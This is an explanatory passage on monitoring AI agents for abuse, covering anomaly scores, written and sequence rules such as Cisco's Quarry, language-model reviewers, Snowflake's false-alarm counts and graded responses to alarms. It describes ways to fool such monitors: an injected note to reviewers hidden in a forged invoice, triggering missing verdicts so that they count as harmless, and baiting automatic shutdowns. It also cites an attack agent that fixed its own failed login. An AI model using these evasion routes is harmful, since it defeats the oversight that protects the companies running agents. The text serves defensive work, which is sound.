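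It can use its reviewers' time better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose it reviews one in ten of the 3,000 sessions just below the first layer's threshold and one in a hundred of the other 95,000, for a total of 1,250 sessions. Each harmful session found in the first group then counts as ten in the estimate, and each one found in the second counts as a hundred. This makes the estimate more precise if most missed sessions scored just below the threshold. It helps little with frauds like session C, which may score lower than many ordinary sessions.

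### An isolation forest as the first filter

Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, measured how many known cases of abuse an isolation forest lets through at different contamination settings. They studied people who use CrowdStrike's security platform, not AI agents. In a typical case, an attacker steals a customer's login and switches off some of the customer's security alerts.

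The isolation forest scores events on the platform using features such as the browser, the network address and the kind of action. The system sends flagged events to the next stage and drops the rest. Flagging 2.5 percent of events caught about 40 percent of the known cases of abuse, and flagging 20 percent caught all of them. The higher rate sends eight times as many events to the next stage, or 20,000 out of every 100,000 instead of 2,500.

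The figures come from only 28 known cases, so even a filter that keeps all 28 could have a true recall of about 90 percent. The cases came from earlier alerts, threat hunters, manual investigations and staged attacks, so they exclude abuse that nobody had noticed, which an isolation forest may be worse at finding.

The next stage in this system is a formula instead of a language model. Drew and colleagues needed it because an event can be rare and harmless, such as a login through an uncommon company network service. Experts ranked warning signs from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad", and the system combines these signs with the anomaly score A into a number N between 0 and 1. The final risk is

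N / (1 + W(1 − A)),

where W is a weight. With W = 1, an event with N = 0.6 gets a risk of 0.55 if its anomaly score is 0.9 and 0.40 if its anomaly score is 0.5. Expert judgement and unusualness thus both affect which events reach an investigator.

The complete system caught 11 of the 28 cases (39 percent), while the company's older written rules caught one. It also produced 30 percent fewer alerts. Drew and colleagues tuned the weights on the same data, which may have inflated the result. They do not state which contamination setting they used. If it was 2.5 percent, the forest did most of the filtering, and nearly every case that passed it raised an alarm. If it was higher, the final threshold must have removed many cases that the forest had kept.

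A five-month trial on new data avoids the tuning problem. Investigators confirmed 23 of the new system's 173 alerts (13 percent) and 71 of the rules' 1,925 alerts (4 percent). The rules' queue of serious alerts had missed 19 of those 23 cases. The two methods evidently found mostly different cases, which is a reason to run both.

### Scores, rules and reviews compared

| | Statistical score | Written rule | Language-model review |
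| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Low | Low per session, but people have to write and update the rules | High per session |
| Explanation | A number, sometimes with the features behind it | The rule and the calls that broke it | A readable account that may be wrong |
| Speed | Fast enough to run before a call | Fast enough to run before a call | Often a second or more per step |
| Past data | Needs a baseline | Needs none, but someone has to foresee the harm | Needs no baseline, but needs the request and its context |

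A statistical score is hard to interpret by itself, so Drew and colleagues show investigators which features, such as an unusual browser, contributed most to each score. During the trial, the investigators noticed that some features kept causing false alarms, and the team changed or removed them. A language model's explanation is easier to read, but a fluent but false account of a crime can take longer to refute than a number.

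Written rules need no baseline, so they work on an agent's first day. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists several, including one that raises an alarm when a command searches an agent's environment for Google Cloud passwords or keys. Rules can still produce many false alarms. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes how coding agents set off rules meant to catch human intruders. For instance, when an installation fails, an agent may try one workaround after another, much as an intruder would.

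Language-model reviewers depend least on an agent's past behavior. Meta's AlignmentCheck, for example, worked on a benchmark where trained detectors did no better than chance. But a reviewer that reads the whole trace can be misled by text an attacker has put there. A forged invoice could include a note to reviewers saying that the finance director has approved the new account. AlignmentCheck reduces this risk by leaving out the tools' responses, but then it can't check whether the agent reported them correctly.

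A reviewer can also fail to reach a verdict, for example because the trace is too long or because it answers in the wrong format. If the software treats every missing verdict as harmless, an attacker can avoid detection by causing such failures. *Beyond the Prompt*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a detector that records missing verdicts as failures. It splits long sessions into overlapping parts and removes sensitive data before a model reads them. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the whole session fails.

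### Rules for sequences of harmless calls

Cisco's Project Quarry, released in October 2026, combines models and rules in one framework. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for detecting attacks that emerge only across sequences of harmless actions. According to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, its design draws on Snort and YARA, established tools that match network traffic and files against written patterns.

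In Quarry, classifiers and language models assess whether text contains suspicious instructions, while exact rules check commands, string matches and the order of operations. *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* (Antipov, 2026) gives credential theft as an example. An agent may have good reason to open a configuration file or contact an outside server. If it opens a credentials file and then contacts an outside server, Quarry can flag the sequence and show an analyst the operations that triggered the alarm.

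A rule like this should probably exempt approved destinations, because an agent that logs in to an outside service also reads a credential and then contacts a server. For the invoice agent, a company could write a rule against calling `export_vendors` after reading an attachment from outside. This rule would catch the export in session D even if the tool had been called before, when a rule for first calls would no longer help. But it would also flag a clerk's legitimate export request if the agent had read an invoice earlier in the same session.

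Quarry can check stored logs or running agents, but other software has to turn its findings into warnings, blocks or quarantines. Cisco recommends that people check all rules written by a language model before using them to block calls.

Antipov uses the July breach of Hugging Face to explain why sequences matter, since most of the roughly 17,600 agent actions that investigators reconstructed looked like ordinary operations. Cisco used the published timeline to estimate where Quarry might have raised an alarm, but it has not run Quarry on the real logs. Anyone who already knows how an attack happened can write a rule that matches it. It would be better to settle the rules first and then count the alarms they raise on both the attack and a month of ordinary work.

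### Authorised work that looks like an attack

Snowflake has published results from such a count on ordinary work. Its detector processes sessions in two stages and is designed mainly to detect people who misuse agents for hacking. Snowflake notes that OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents for actions that don't fit the user's intent.

Reviewers examined 610 sessions that Snowflake's detector had flagged in internal data.

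| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Further context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |

Even if every unresolved case were a real detection, precision would be only 8 percent. The false alarms came from work such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, which involves many of the same steps as an attack. Snowflake concludes that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for context. This is a reason for caution about the 95 percent in Google's inventory example. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many harmful sessions the detector missed.

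Reviewers needed the original request and evidence of authorisation to decide these cases. A company could give its language model the same information, such as the ticket that approves a security test. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* reports that additional context improved accuracy in internal tests. A list of who may request a vendor export would help the invoice agent's monitor.

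### Matching the response to the evidence

An alarm that is right 3 percent of the time can justify a phone call but seldom a shutdown. Suppose a response costs C if the alarm is false and prevents a harm of H if it is true. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, responding is worthwhile on average when

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H).

For a suspicious payment of 20,000 euros, asking a clerk might cost 5 euros in time, so asking pays off if p exceeds 0.025 percent, or one in 4,000. Stopping the agent for an afternoon might cost 2,000 euros, so p would have to exceed 9 percent. At Snowflake's confirmed precision of 3.4 percent, the company should ask the clerk but let the agent keep running.

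| Evidence | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sixty calls on the last working day | Log the session | Almost none |
| A vendor's first payment to a new account | Hold the call and ask a person | A short delay |
| A slow rise in vendor lookups without payments | Narrow permissions, for example by capping lookups | Some legitimate tasks fail |
| A vendor export that a language model links to a hidden instruction | Pause the session and save its state | One task waits |
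| Proof that an attacker controls the agent | Stop the agent and revoke its credentials | All of its work stops |

Several products support graded responses. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) describes one that allows an action, holds it for a user's approval or blocks it before it completes. The product also accounts for what an agent's credentials can reach. Sysdig, which sells the product, treats reading a password for a test system as noise but reading the key to a live system as an incident. The live system's key corresponds to a larger H in the formula, which lowers the probability needed to justify a response.

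Google's platform also has controls that apply before an agent acts. Its release notes describe policies that compare tool calls with the user's intent. They also describe confirmation rules for agents that operate a computer, and these rules can cover financial transactions. Administrators can make such safeguards mandatory across the company. For session C, a required confirmation would be more useful than a later finding from Agent Anomaly Detection, provided the person confirming the payment checks the account number.

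For severe alarms, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends an automatic sequence. The software first saves the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations, because investigators may lose this evidence once the agent stops. It then revokes the agent's credentials, because if it only ended the process, someone could restart the agent with the same permissions. Finally, it notifies dependent workflows so they can switch to a fallback. AWS recommends automation because an agent can keep doing damage for hours while staff decide what to do. Sysdig cites an attack in which an AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds.

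### The harm of a false stop

A false stop can cause errors as well as delays. Suppose the monitor halts the invoice agent during the month-end batch in session B, after the agent pays the fourth invoice but before it posts the ledger entry. Six vendors remain unpaid, and the ledger doesn't show the fourth payment. If a clerk or a restarted agent relies on the ledger to find open invoices, the company may pay that vendor twice. In a hospital, a false stop could leave a patient without an appointment if the agent had cancelled the old one but not yet booked a new one.

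AWS recommends that several people approve an agent's return to service. This makes it less likely that someone restores a compromised agent too early, but it also keeps an agent offline longer after a false alarm. Fallbacks limit the damage only if they work, so AWS also advises testing the whole procedure every quarter.

Attackers can exploit automatic stops. Someone who wants to disrupt the company could send it harmless invoices containing phrases that resemble hidden instructions. If each one triggers a shutdown, the attacker can stop all payments without gaining control of the agent. Pausing only the session that read the suspicious invoice would limit the disruption.

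A company can also choose which of an agent's permissions to revoke. The invoice agent could immediately lose its permission to pay or export data but keep its permission to post the ledger entry for a payment already made. That would keep the books consistent if the alarm was false and stop the agent from sending more money if it was real.
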